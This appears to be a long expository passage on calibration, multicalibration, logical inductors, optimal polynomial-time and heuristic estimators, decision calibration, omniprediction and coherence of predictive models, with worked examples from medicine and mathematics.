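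The continuity requirement excludes this bettor. A permitted trader might buy one share at prices below 0.49, none above 0.50, and a linearly decreasing fraction in between. If the price is 0.4999, the sentence is true, but the trader buys only a hundredth of a share and gains about 0.005. The reasoner can reduce such gains further by moving the price closer to 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to 1/2. If the sentence instead says that its price is below 0.8, the price converges to 0.8. The calibration theorem then implies that the frequency of truth has a limit point at 0.8, so the price must often fall just below the threshold and sometimes just above it, without a pattern that an efficient trader could use.

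Online forecasters can protect themselves from tests that change abruptly at a particular price by choosing at random between two neighbouring forecasts, but this works only if the outcome is fixed before the random choice. It doesn't work for χₙ, which refers to the price that the reasoner actually announces. If the choice is between 0.49 and 0.50, χₙ is true when the reasoner announces 0.49 and false when it announces 0.50, so a bettor who sees the price wins about 1/2 either way. Randomising would work for a sentence about the probability of announcing a low price, because the reasoner settles that probability before making the random choice.

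The basic construction of OI has a similar limitation. Dwork and colleagues assume that the true probabilities p* do not depend on the predictions, and their proof bounds the number of corrections by showing that each one brings the predictor closer to p*. For a sentence like χₙ, p* does depend on the prediction. If the first prediction is 1/2, the outcome is 0, so the prediction is too high by 1/2 and the squared distance is 1/4. Correcting the prediction to 0 makes the outcome 1, and the squared distance rises to 1. The next correction sets the prediction to 1, which makes the outcome 0 again, and the corrections never end. If p* depended continuously on the prediction, some prediction would equal the probability it produced, although repeated correction might not find it.

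Logical inductors also assign accurate probabilities to ordinary claims about themselves. For example, one such claim for each day n is that the inductor's probability for φₙ on that day lies between 0.3 and 0.4. The probability it assigns to this claim approaches 1 on the days when its probability for φₙ is clearly inside the range, and 0 on the days when it is clearly outside. An inductor's current probabilities also agree, in the limit, with its expectations of its later ones. Roughly, conditional on later giving a sentence a probability above 0.95, the inductor already gives it a probability of at least 0.95.

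This self-trust theorem uses a blurred threshold for the later price because of paradoxical sentences. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its price on some later day is below 1/2. If that price is 1/2 or more, the sentence is false, so a logical inductor gives a price near 0 to the conjunction of the sentence and the claim that its later price will be at least 1/2. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would require the reasoner to trust a later price that it could prove wrong.

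### Objections and replies

The criterion's most serious weakness is that nobody can say when its guarantees will take effect. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this themselves. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. Then we could decide whether any given sentence has a proof by searching for one while checking whether the price ever falls short of 1 by more than some margin after the day computed for that margin. If the sentence is a theorem, the search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so the price eventually violates the bound for some margin. But no algorithm can decide which sentences have proofs in a theory strong enough to describe computations.

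"Logical Induction" states that this limit applies to every logical inductor, and it leaves open how running time trades off against speed of convergence. The proof rules out a bound that holds for all theorems at once, including those with enormously long proofs. It does not exclude useful rates for narrower classes of sentences with quick feedback. Multicalibration has such rates because it considers only cases with known outcomes.

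The known algorithm is also too slow to be practical. Each day it tries one price list after another, and for each list it may have to check every assignment of true and false to the sentences involved. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis and weights it by simplicity. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but statisticians routinely use its basic idea of combining many experts and rewarding the accurate ones. A logical inductor is at least computable, and its experts, the traders, can be much simpler. For example, if the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to 0.8, a trader can detect and correct the error whatever φ means.

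A reasoner who has to act today may also object that a logical inductor's prices can be incoherent on any given day. They may even contradict facts that the deductive process has already proved. "Logical Induction" accepts this and points to its theorems about linear relations as a form of approximate coherence at finite times. Those theorems show that violations shrink to zero along any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, but they do not identify a day on which a given set of prices is safe to use.

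Another complaint is that a logical inductor never becomes certain of some general truths, however many instances it sees. If a program never halts but the axioms cannot prove this, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "this program halts" stays above some positive number forever. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every true generalisation of this kind. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "this program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0.

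The algorithm also gives little insight into how good reasoning proceeds. It cannot focus on a question that matters for a decision, and it finds new ideas only by going through all possible traders. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that the way it updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and they leave open the possibility of a more principled account of the individual steps.

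For practical use, the longer paper suggests dropping the requirement that prices resist every polynomial-time trader. One could instead choose a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders, then find approximately stable prices with standard methods such as gradient descent. The paper leaves it as an empirical question whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns. The system would face a fixed class of tests, as a multicalibrated predictor does.

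## Estimating mathematical quantities so that no efficient test predicts the error

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, but nobody can say when its guarantees take effect. Many mathematical questions come in large families, such as whether a given seven-digit number is prime. A reasoner can aim for a standard closer to multicalibration on these families, averaging errors over cases. The answers are fixed and computable, so all the uncertainty comes from limited computing power.

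Kosoy (2016) proposed such a standard in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, a year before the first paper on multicalibration. In Kosoy's example, a friend sees the licence plate 7614829 and bets at 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers near that size are prime, but this one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the chance to about 0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or 22%. Betting that it is prime makes money on average if the chance is above 1/11, so it is a good bet, even though the number is in fact composite (271 × 28,099).

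### The least squared error among efficient programs

For each size k, let the cases x come from some distribution, and let f(x) be the correct answer. This is 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no question and otherwise a number within fixed bounds. A program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if its running time is polynomial in k and, for every other such program Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

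where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k^d for every d. The definition needs this margin because Q could have the answers to finitely many cases written into it. Kosoy also considers other margins, as well as programs that toss coins or receive advice, a string that depends only on k and may be hard to compute.

For example, suppose each case consists of h(u) and a random string v of zeros and ones, where h is a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. The quantity to estimate is whether the number of positions where u and v both have a 1 is odd. The case determines u and therefore the answer, yet the constant estimate 1/2 is optimal. As with the encrypted messages, a noticeably smaller squared error would let someone guess the answers correctly more than half the time. A theorem of cryptography rules this out for any h that is hard to invert.

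### Errors that no efficient function predicts

Kosoy's second condition is that for every efficient function S with bounded values,

E[(P(x) − f(x)) · S(x, P(x))] ≈ 0.

This is the same kind of test as in multicalibration, with the mathematical answer in place of the outcome. The two conditions are nearly equivalent. Suppose S lies between −1 and 1 and its average product with the error f(x) − P(x) is c. Then, as in the correction step for outcome indistinguishability, adding cS to P reduces the squared error by at least c². If P is optimal with margin ε, c can therefore be at most √ε. (The improved program must contain an approximation of c, which may vary with k, so this direction requires a very short advice string.)

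Conversely, suppose P passes all these tests. For any rival Q, the difference Q − P is an efficient function, so its correlation with P's error is close to zero. Q's squared error is therefore about P's squared error plus E[(Q − P)²], so Q does no better.

The function S may take the estimate as an input, which is what distinguishes multicalibration from multiaccuracy. This makes no difference here if P is deterministic, because S also has polynomial time and can run P itself. The condition then amounts to multicalibration on every group that a polynomial-time program can recognise. S can also run P on other cases, as a distinguisher with oracle access would. S needs to be given the estimate only if P is randomised, because S can't reproduce P's random choices.

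More importantly, a multicalibrated predictor may be larger than its tests, whereas Kosoy's tests may use more time than the estimator, as long as both run in polynomial time. Repeated correction therefore doesn't produce an optimal estimator. The number of corrections is of order 1/ε², which exceeds every polynomial if ε shrinks faster than every 1/k^d.

### Which laws of probability carry over

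Optimal estimators are approximately calibrated. If a fraction α of the estimates lie between a and b, the average answer for those cases is within √(ε/α) of that range, given enough advice.

Kosoy also proves that if optimal estimators of two quantities both satisfy the correlation condition, their sum is an optimal estimator of the quantities' sum. This makes the estimates approximately coherent. Let P₁ and P₂ estimate the answers to "A?" and "not A?", and let s = P₁ + P₂ − 1. The true answers add up to 1, so s is the sum of the two errors. Because s can be computed efficiently, its correlation with each error is close to zero, and so is E[s²], which is the sum of those two correlations. The same argument works for any fixed linear relation between answers. It also shows that two optimal estimators of the same quantity nearly agree on average.

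As with ordinary conditional probabilities, dividing the estimate for "L and M" by the estimate for M gives an optimal estimator of L on the cases where M is true, unless those cases are too rare. The product rule for independent events also has a counterpart, which applies when learning one answer doesn't help an efficient program predict the other. However, an estimate of 1 doesn't guarantee that the answer is 1.

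If it is hard enough to recognise that M is false, the estimates of L given M are nearly unique even in cases where M is false. This goes beyond ordinary probability, because a bounded reasoner can ask what would follow from a false mathematical claim, whereas in classical logic everything follows from it.

### When an optimal estimator exists

Proving that a particular program is optimal is usually difficult, because one has to show that no efficient program does better. Kosoy's general existence theorems use a weaker margin. Suppose the best squared error within some time limit is 1/4, and we repeatedly square the limit. The error cannot fall below zero, so at most 1/(4δ) of these steps can reduce it by more than δ. Kosoy's margin may therefore be large for some time limits, but it must be small for most of them, counting each squaring equally.

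With this margin, every problem has an optimal estimator if programs may receive advice of logarithmic length. The advice is the best short program, which may be very hard or even impossible to compute.

No advice is necessary if an efficient program can generate cases together with estimates of their answers that are right on average. The example with h has this property, because a program can choose u first and then compute h(u). The estimator generates a sample of these cases and estimates, tries every program up to a logarithmic length on it, and uses the one with the smallest squared error.

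Some problems have no optimal estimator that works without advice. Suppose all cases of size k have the same yes-or-no answer. For every k, either the program "always 1" or the program "always 0" makes no errors, so an optimal estimator would have to be nearly perfect at every size. If no efficient program can find the answers, no such estimator exists. A logical inductor avoids this problem because a trader that always bets on "yes" must carry its losses from one day to the next.

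### Estimates based on given arguments

Kosoy's estimator has to do as well as every efficient program. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, study estimators that only have to account for the arguments they are given, much as a proof checker only checks the proof it is given. They call these algorithms heuristic estimators and write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π.

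In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on through √120. Without any computation, each of the twenty digits should count as 4.5, so the estimate is 90. An argument that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a second argument, that the digit for √102 is 4, brings it back to 90. With all twenty digits, the estimate reaches the true value of 78.

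Their principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They first express it through two conditions on the estimator's estimates of its own output. Iterated estimation requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is part of Π. An estimator that knows only the first digit should expect its estimate after learning the second to be 90.5, its current estimate. Error orthogonality requires that

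G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π. In other words, no estimate of another quantity X based on those arguments should help to predict the error.

Let X be the first digit. The error of the original estimate, Y − 90, is correlated with X. If the digits were random, the average of X(Y − 90) would be 8.25, the variance of a random digit. The condition allows this correlation because the estimate of 90 didn't use the argument about the first digit. Once Π contains that argument, the error comes only from the other nineteen digits, and the correlation must vanish. Kosoy's tests include every efficient function, whereas the tests here include only what the given arguments support.

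Christiano and colleagues find both conditions appealing but hard to use. An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation by treating questions about its own output as a special case and returning its current estimate. The conditions also don't directly constrain estimates of simple quantities, because even their simplest consequences involve the estimator's own code.

### Accuracy over a distribution

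The second approach replaces the outer estimate with a real average. Suppose Y comes from a known distribution of expressions. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X, which is some other function of the expression, if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0.

Christiano and colleagues borrow the term multiaccuracy for estimators that satisfy this for every predictor in a set. They also want f to be accurate with respect to itself. This is the overconfidence test from low-degree multicalibration, applied to the whole population.

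An estimate is accurate with respect to X if adding a multiple of X to it can't reduce its squared error. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of the predictors with the smallest squared error, so this sum is accurate with respect to each predictor and to itself. But finding the weights requires the average product of every pair of predictors.

### Why two simple predictors can be hard to combine

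The first case study estimates the average product of n jointly normal variables with mean zero. If cᵢⱼ is the covariance of variables i and j, this average for four variables is c₁₂c₃₄ + c₁₃c₂₄ + c₁₄c₂₃, with one term for each way of dividing them into pairs. Twenty variables have 654,729,075 pairings. Computing the sum is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

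A natural predictor adds up only some of the pairings, which can be quick even when there are many of them. For example, dividing 20 variables into five groups of four and multiplying five sums like the one above covers 243 pairings. If the covariances are independent standard normal numbers, each such predictor is right on average and accurate with respect to itself.

Combining two predictors is difficult because the exact regression weights require an exact count of the pairings they share. This count equals the average product of the two predictors. If each covers m pairings and they share r, regression adds the predictors and multiplies the sum by m/(m + r), which is 1 if they share nothing and 1/2 if they are identical.

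Christiano and colleagues prove that this count is #P-hard by encoding the satisfiability problem 3-SAT in the pairings. One set contains the pairings that give each basic fact the same truth value wherever it appears. The other contains the pairings that make every claim true, whether or not those truth values are consistent. Both predictors are quick to compute, but the pairings that belong to both sets correspond exactly to the solutions of the 3-SAT problem. The theorem covers only weighted sums of the two predictors. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other efficient way of combining them is exactly accurate either.

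Approximating the overlap takes much less computation than finding it exactly. Drawing ten thousand random pairings from one set and counting how many belong to the other usually gives the shared fraction to within 0.01. An exact method has to distinguish an empty overlap from a single shared pairing among 2³⁰⁰, a difference that an approximate method can ignore.

Their algorithm uses this sampling method and then applies regression. It is efficient unless the predictors are nearly redundant. For two predictors with a positive correlation ρ, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/(1 − ρ)⁴, so a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by 10,000 compared with no correlation. When the predictors are almost the same, small errors in their estimated overlap can produce huge weights of opposite sign. Christiano and colleagues believe that penalising large weights would remove the dependence on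 correlation, but that the result might no longer be accurate with respect to itself. They leave open whether any efficient method can avoid both problems.

Multicalibration tolerates small errors. Its tests and outcomes are also bounded, so a modest sample gives reliable averages. By contrast, the squared product of 20 independent standard normal variables has a mean of 1 but a variance of about 3.5 billion, so sampling covariances directly would take billions of samples. Christiano and colleagues avoid this by sampling pairings instead.

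The other advantage is that each case in a multicalibration sample comes with its outcome. For a hard mathematical quantity, computing even one correct answer may be infeasible. Kosoy addresses this by assuming that cases can be generated together with their answers. In the problem with normal variables, a formula takes the place of known answers, because the average product of a predictor with the true answer equals the number of pairings the predictor covers.

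### The permanent

The second case study concerns the permanent of an n × n matrix. To compute it, choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all such choices. This is also #P-hard. Christiano and colleagues consider three quick estimates:

- The row estimate multiplies the row sums and scales the result by n!/nⁿ.
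- The column estimate does the same with the column sums.
- The matrix estimate raises the sum of all entries to the power n and scales it by n!/n²ⁿ.

For matrices of independent standard normal entries, the regression weights can be calculated exactly, so it is easy to combine the estimates accurately. But the combined estimate can be negative even for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. For example, for a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, the estimate is about −0.002, while the permanent is 0.

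For matrices without negative entries, it seems more natural to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the matrix estimate, but the result isn't accurate in the required sense. That sense concerns additive corrections, and this combination corrects the matrix estimate by multiplying it by two ratios, the row estimate over the matrix estimate and the column estimate over the matrix estimate. The ratios are needed because the matrix estimate ignores the rule that the entries must come from different rows and columns. The combination is never negative for such matrices. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), whose permanent is 1, the row and column estimates are both 1.5 and the matrix estimate is 2, so the combination gives 1.125.

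Christiano and colleagues therefore reject accuracy as a formal version of their principle. They give even more weight to the objection that the choice of distribution is arbitrary. A clinic's patients come from some population, but nothing about a particular matrix determines which other matrices to average over. Kosoy's standard also depends on a choice of distribution. The 2024 paper does not find a satisfactory replacement for accuracy.

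### Matching the accuracy of sampling

The Alignment Research Center, the research group behind the paper, adopted a more concrete goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025), which considers the average output of a function, such as a neural network, over random inputs. Running the function on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results gives an estimate with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The group conjectures that an estimator with a suitable explanation of the function's structure can do at least as well in about the same time, using deduction instead of sampling.

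The group has no formal definition of deduction, but it gives an example. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a function's average output, but the function returns 1 on all hundred inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a deductive estimator would count only the hundred checked and estimate 100/2ⁿ, until it received an explanation that covered the rest.

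To rule out the cheat of stating the average in the explanation, the conjecture adds a second input, the context, and measures the estimator's average error over random contexts. The new standard still depends on a distribution, which was the main objection to accuracy, but it no longer requires errors to be exactly uncorrelated with anything. A small squared error still limits every correlation, because the average product of the error and a test with values between −1 and 1 can't exceed the root-mean-square error.

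This change of goal made progress possible on problems like those in the case studies. The Alignment Research Center reports a deductive method that competes with sampling at estimating the permanent of a random matrix and the fraction of truth assignments that satisfy a random set of clauses. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for a simple type of neural network with random weights. If the network's layers are wide enough, the method estimates its average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computation, without running the network. The center hopes to extend this to trained networks to estimate the probability of harmful outputs too rare to appear in a sample.

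## What the guarantees are worth when predictions guide choices

The standards so far judge probabilities by their errors, but an agent that uses probabilities to choose a medical treatment cares how the patients fare. Economists have long valued predictions by the payoff of the decisions they lead to. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) traces this approach to David Blackwell's work of 1951. By this measure, an error matters only if it changes a choice, so even a small error can matter in every case if the probabilities are near the point where the best choice changes.

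### Acting as if the predictions were true

Let u(a, y) be the utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a when the outcome is y. If outcome 1 has probability v, the action's average utility is

u(a, v) = v·u(a, 1) + (1 − v)·u(a, 0).

An agent that trusts the predictor takes the action a with the highest utility u(a, p(x)). Collina and colleagues prove that if the expected calibration error is at most ε, no rule based only on the prediction can beat this agent's average utility by more than 2ε.

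To prove this, let r be the fraction of cases with prediction v that have outcome 1. In these cases, action a has an average utility of u(a, r), whereas the agent expected u(a, v). The difference is (r − v)(u(a, 1) − u(a, 0)), whose absolute value is at most |r − v| because utilities lie between 0 and 1. The average of |r − v| over all cases is the calibration error, so real and expected utility differ by at most ε for any rule based on the prediction. The agent therefore gets at least its expected utility minus ε, and a rival gets at most its own expected utility plus ε. Since no rival has a higher expected utility than the agent, a rival can do better than the agent by at most 2ε.

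The bound is tight. Suppose the agent earns 1 for correctly guessing a yes-or-no outcome, the prediction is just below 1/2, and the true frequency of "yes" is 1/2 + ε. The agent always guesses "no" and earns 2ε less on average than someone who always guesses "yes".

According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), perfect calibration gives an agent "no surprises" and "no regrets". The agent gets the utility it expected, and no other rule based on the predictions would have done better.

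For an example, suppose a doctor has to decide whether to give antibiotics to patients who may develop sepsis, with these utilities:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| No antibiotics | 0.2 | 1 |

If a patient's risk of sepsis is v, giving antibiotics has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2v and withholding them has an expected utility of 1 − 0.8v, so the doctor should treat if v is above 1/3. If the predictor gives everyone a risk of 0.3 but half the patients develop sepsis, the doctor withholds treatment, expecting an average utility of 0.76 but getting 0.6. Treating everyone would have given 0.7, so the loss is 0.1, well below the bound of 0.4 for a calibration error of 0.2. A prediction of 0.8 would have been further from the truth but caused no loss, because antibiotics are the right choice at both 0.8 and the true rate of 0.5.

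### Rivals who see more than the prediction

Collina and colleagues imagine a population where 80% of female and 20% of male patients develop sepsis. The constant prediction 0.5 is calibrated, and a doctor who trusts it treats everyone, for an average utility of 0.7. No rule based only on this prediction does better. A doctor who also knows each patient's sex treats only the women, for an average utility of 0.64 among women, 0.84 among men, and 0.74 overall.

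Multicalibration on the two groups removes this advantage. A predictor that uses only the patient's sex must then give women 0.8 and men 0.2, and the doctor who trusts it makes the same choices as the rival. The 2ε argument also applies within each group, so if the multicalibration error is at most ε, a rival who sees the prediction and the group gains at most 2ε from its choices in that group, averaged over the whole population. With an error of 0.01, this allows a gain of up to 0.2 per person in a group that makes up 10% of the population.

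Rivals outside the class can gain more. If sepsis occurs in patients with exactly one of two traits, as in the earlier example, the constant prediction 0.5 still passes on groups defined by single traits, and the doctor again gets 0.7. A rival who can combine the traits treats only the patients who need it and gets 0.8. If working out who needs treatment required breaking a cryptographic code, no computationally efficient rival could gain the extra 0.1.

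The doctor may also know things the predictor doesn't. Collina and colleagues study a doctor and a program that see different facts about a patient and take turns announcing probabilities. They assume that each party's announcements are calibrated even when grouped by the other party's previous announcement. Whenever one party's announcements differ much from the other's last ones, the squared error falls substantially. The error can't fall this much many times, so the two soon nearly agree on most patients. But they can agree without pooling their knowledge. If each sees only one of the two traits above, both start by announcing 0.5 and agree immediately.

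### One predictor for many users

Different people use the same forecast for different decisions. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9, so it pays to carry it when the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone planning a garden party has other losses and another threshold. Usually, one would train a separate model for each loss function. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced a predictor that serves many loss functions at once. It is an omnipredictor for a set of loss functions and a class of rules if, for every loss function ℓ and rule c among them,

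E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε,

where k(v) is the action with the smallest expected loss if outcome 1 has probability v. Users need only the predictions and their own loss function to find k.

*Omnipredictors* showed that multicalibration is enough for all convex loss functions that don't change too steeply. Among the cases with prediction v, a rival c may give many different answers. Because the loss is convex, c does no worse if these are replaced with two averages, one for the cases with outcome 1 and one for those with outcome 0. Multicalibration makes c nearly uncorrelated with the outcome among these cases, so the two averages are almost equal. The rival can therefore do only slightly better than a single answer for all these cases, and the best single answer is about k(v).

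A later argument needs less than multicalibration and also works for losses that are not convex. In a world where the predictions are the true probabilities, the agent does at least as well as the rival in every case. The rival can win in the real world only if its loss is lower than in the simulated one or the agent's is higher. For any action, the real loss minus the simulated loss is

(ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a))·(y − p(x)),

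which is a stake times an error. The rival's stake depends on the case alone, so a multiaccuracy test covers it. The agent's stake depends on the prediction alone, so a calibration test covers it. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends this result to outcomes with more than two values.

As the probability of outcome 1 rises, the agent never switches to an action that does worse under outcome 1 relative to outcome 0. Its stake therefore moves in only one direction, which makes it a weighted average of tests that change sign at most once. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) uses these threshold tests instead of full calibration. With 100 possible predictions, there are 101 threshold tests, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ sign patterns. So for a finite list of losses and rules, about 1/ε² cases are enough, up to logarithmic factors, while multicalibration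 takes 1/ε³.

A stronger version of omniprediction requires multicalibration, though omniprediction itself does not. In *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, Gopalan, Kim and Reingold let an adversary see the predictor and then choose a different loss function and rival for each predicted value. They prove that a predictor withstands this adversary for all suitably bounded convex losses if and only if it is swap multicalibrated, meaning that it passes the multicalibration test even when each predicted value is checked on its own worst group. If one condition holds with a small error, the other holds with an error of at most about the square root of that. Withstanding the adversary for squared error alone is equivalent to both conditions. Swap multicalibration takes little extra work, because the original multicalibration algorithm already achieves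 it.

### Tests tied to the agent's own choices

The word "swap" comes from swap regret, the most an agent could have gained by replacing every use of one action with some other action. If a doctor has no swap regret, then each treatment was on average the best choice for the patients who received it.

For a single agent, this takes just one test per action. Collina and colleagues require the average prediction to equal the average outcome among the cases where the agent chooses that action. Because utility is linear in the outcome, every action's average utility in those cases then equals its average predicted utility, which is highest for the action the agent chose. If each test has an error of at most ε, the swap regret is at most 2ε times the number of actions.

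Such a predictor may be badly miscalibrated. Suppose half the patients the doctor treats have a prediction of 0.6 and a true risk of 0.9, while the other half have a prediction of 0.8 and a true risk of 0.5. The average prediction and the average true risk are both 0.7, so the doctor gets the expected utility of 0.66 and has no reason to change anything. But another doctor, whose harsher drug is worth giving only when the risk is above 0.7, would treat the patients with a true risk of 0.5 and leave out those with a true risk of 0.9.

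*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach as decision calibration, for outcomes with many possible values, such as a list of skin diseases. For each loss function and decision rule in a set, the average loss must be the same on real outcomes as on simulated ones. Requiring this for all loss functions is equivalent to full calibration of the predicted distributions, which can take a number of cases exponential in the number of diseases. If every user chooses among a limited number of actions, a number of cases polynomial in the numbers of actions and diseases is enough. The paper's method improved decisions based on neural networks that classified skin lesions and ImageNet photographs.

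Decision calibration doesn't make predictions informative. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) points out that always predicting the average outcome passes. Collina and colleagues prevent this by adding a test for each existing model M that the new predictor should match, with the stake M(x) − p(x). Since

(M − y)² − (p − y)² = (M − p)² − 2(M − p)(y − p),

a predictor that passes this test with error ε has a mean squared error at most 2ε above that of M, and a lower one if the two differ substantially.

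All these guarantees hold only on average, which may not reassure an individual patient. Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, propose that the patient insure the decision by betting against the forecaster. In their example, Alice gains $10 if a product works for her and loses $2 if it doesn't. At a forecast of 50%, she expects to gain $4. She agrees to pay the forecaster $6 if the product works and to receive $6 if it doesn't, which is a fair bet at 50%. She then gains $4 either way. If the true chance was only 10%, the forecaster bears the loss, which averages $4.80. In general, the right stake is the difference between the agent's losses under the two outcomes, the same quantity as in the tests above.

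Someone who knows the product will fail could use these bets to take the forecaster's money. Zhao and Ermon therefore let the forecaster charge a small margin on each bet and adjust it using past gains and losses. They prove that the forecaster's average loss then tends to zero, even against malicious customers.

### Coherence between present and future predictions

An agent that can gather information before acting also needs to predict what it will believe once it has that information. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model predictively coherent if its current prediction P equals its expected future prediction Q. Q is the average of the predictions the model would make after each possible set of new data, weighted by the model's own probabilities for those data. Updating by the rules of conditional probability guarantees that P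 = Q, but many machine learning models update in other ways. The requirement resembles iterated estimation for heuristic estimators, and logical inductors satisfy a version of it in the limit.

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 0.5 and considers a positive and a negative lab test equally likely. It would raise the risk to 0.9 after a positive test and lower it to 0.3 after a negative one. The average is 0.6, so the model is incoherent. A bookie can exploit it using shares that pay 1 if the patient does not develop sepsis:

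1. Before the test, the bookie sells the model a share at its current price of 0.50.
2. The bookie also buys a promise that the model will pay out, after the test, whatever its new price for the share is. That price will be 0.10 or 0.70, so the model considers 0.40 fair for the promise.
3. After the test, the bookie buys a share from the model at the new price.

The model pays the new price as promised and receives the same amount for the share in step 3, so the two payments cancel. The two shares also cancel. The model has therefore lost 0.10, regardless of the test result or what happens to the patient.

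How much the bookie can take depends on the model's wealth. Reason and colleagues require the model to be able to cover the largest payment it could owe on everything it has sold, without counting the shares it holds. If the model starts with 1, the bookie can trade at most 1/1.1 shares, for a sure profit of about 0.091. In general, the bookie can guarantee a profit of D/(1 + D) of the model's starting wealth, where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Reason and colleagues prove that no set of trades at the model's prices can guarantee more.

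The model's numbers also can't all be accurate. If half the tests are positive, and sepsis follows 90% of positive tests and 30% of negative ones, then 60% of patients develop sepsis. As within a bundle, the incoherence shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one.

### When incoherence changes a choice

Reason and colleagues studied agents that choose which data to collect. A standard approach is to pick the measurement that most reduces uncertainty about some target. One common formula subtracts the expected uncertainty after the measurement from the uncertainty of the current prediction P. Another uses the uncertainty of Q in place of that of P. The two formulas agree for a coherent model but can favour different measurements for an incoherent one. A model is action coherent for a given formula if replacing P with Q leaves its choice unchanged. Predictive coherence implies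 action coherence, but an action-coherent model need not be predictively coherent. For example, if P and Q differ in the same way for every candidate measurement, the ranking may stay the same.

In one experiment, a regression model used a mean-field approximation, which ignores correlations between its parameters. It started with 25 data points and chose 100 more, one at a time. Reason and colleagues compared its average log loss, a measure of prediction error, with the loss it had on data chosen by an exact Bayesian method. Its loss was higher by 0.270 with the formula based on P, 0.156 with random choices and 0.008 with the formula based on Q. Because the model was the same each time, the formula based on P was what made its choices worse than random.

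The second experiment used 1,000 simulated classification problems and eight models that approximate Bayesian reasoning in different ways. Each model chose one of ten batches of five data points. The table shows five of these models and an exact Bayesian model. The incoherence ratio is the squared distance between P and Q, divided by the average squared distance of the individual updated predictions from Q. The cost is the extra error from using the formula based on P instead of Q, averaged over all decisions. The last column gives the distance between each model's predictions and the true probabilities before the model received new data.

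| Model | Incoherence ratio | Decisions where the formulas disagreed | Cost per decision | Initial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.171 |
| incTNP, a transformer | 0.010 | 26% | 0.0009 | 0.168 |
| Full Laplace approximation | 0.019 | 33% | 0.0071 | 0.270 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.010 | 80% | 0.0245 | 0.362 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.018 | 52% | 0.0195 | 0.406 |
| MC dropout | 0.117 | 54% | 0.0300 | 0.478 |

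Incoherence changed many choices, but the size of the resulting loss depended mainly on the model's accuracy. The transformer and Bayes by backprop were about equally incoherent, yet the average loss from a disagreement between the formulas was 0.0035 for the transformer and 0.030 for Bayes by backprop. Across the eight models, this average loss had a rank correlation of 0.90 with initial error and 0.24 with the incoherence ratio, though these correlations are based on only eight averages. For individual disagreements, the loss had a correlation of just 0.21 with initial error and close to zero with incoherence.

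### Does accuracy matter more than coherence?

There is a good case for putting accuracy under relevant tests ahead of coherence. The 2ε theorem doesn't require the agent's probabilities to be coherent, and a coherent agent can still make very bad choices if its model of the world is wrong. In another experiment by Reason and colleagues, a model called TabPFN had the lowest log loss on seven of eight real datasets. On the five classification datasets, its incoherence ratio was at least about ten times that of a full Laplace approximation, which was nearly coherent but generally less accurate. Accuracy can also produce coherence, since a predictor that passes rich enough tests on whole bundles can't be very incoherent on average.

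The main argument for coherence is that it can be checked from the model's own answers before anyone acts on them. Accuracy tests need outcomes, which Zhao and colleagues note a hospital may learn late or never. The regression experiment provides a second argument, because testing the model's current predictions would have given the same result whichever formula it used, even though one formula led to much worse data. Tests that also covered the predictions after each possible measurement might have revealed the problem, but someone would have had to know that those predictions mattered. Reason and colleagues suggest that such effects may compound in longer plans, but they did not test this.

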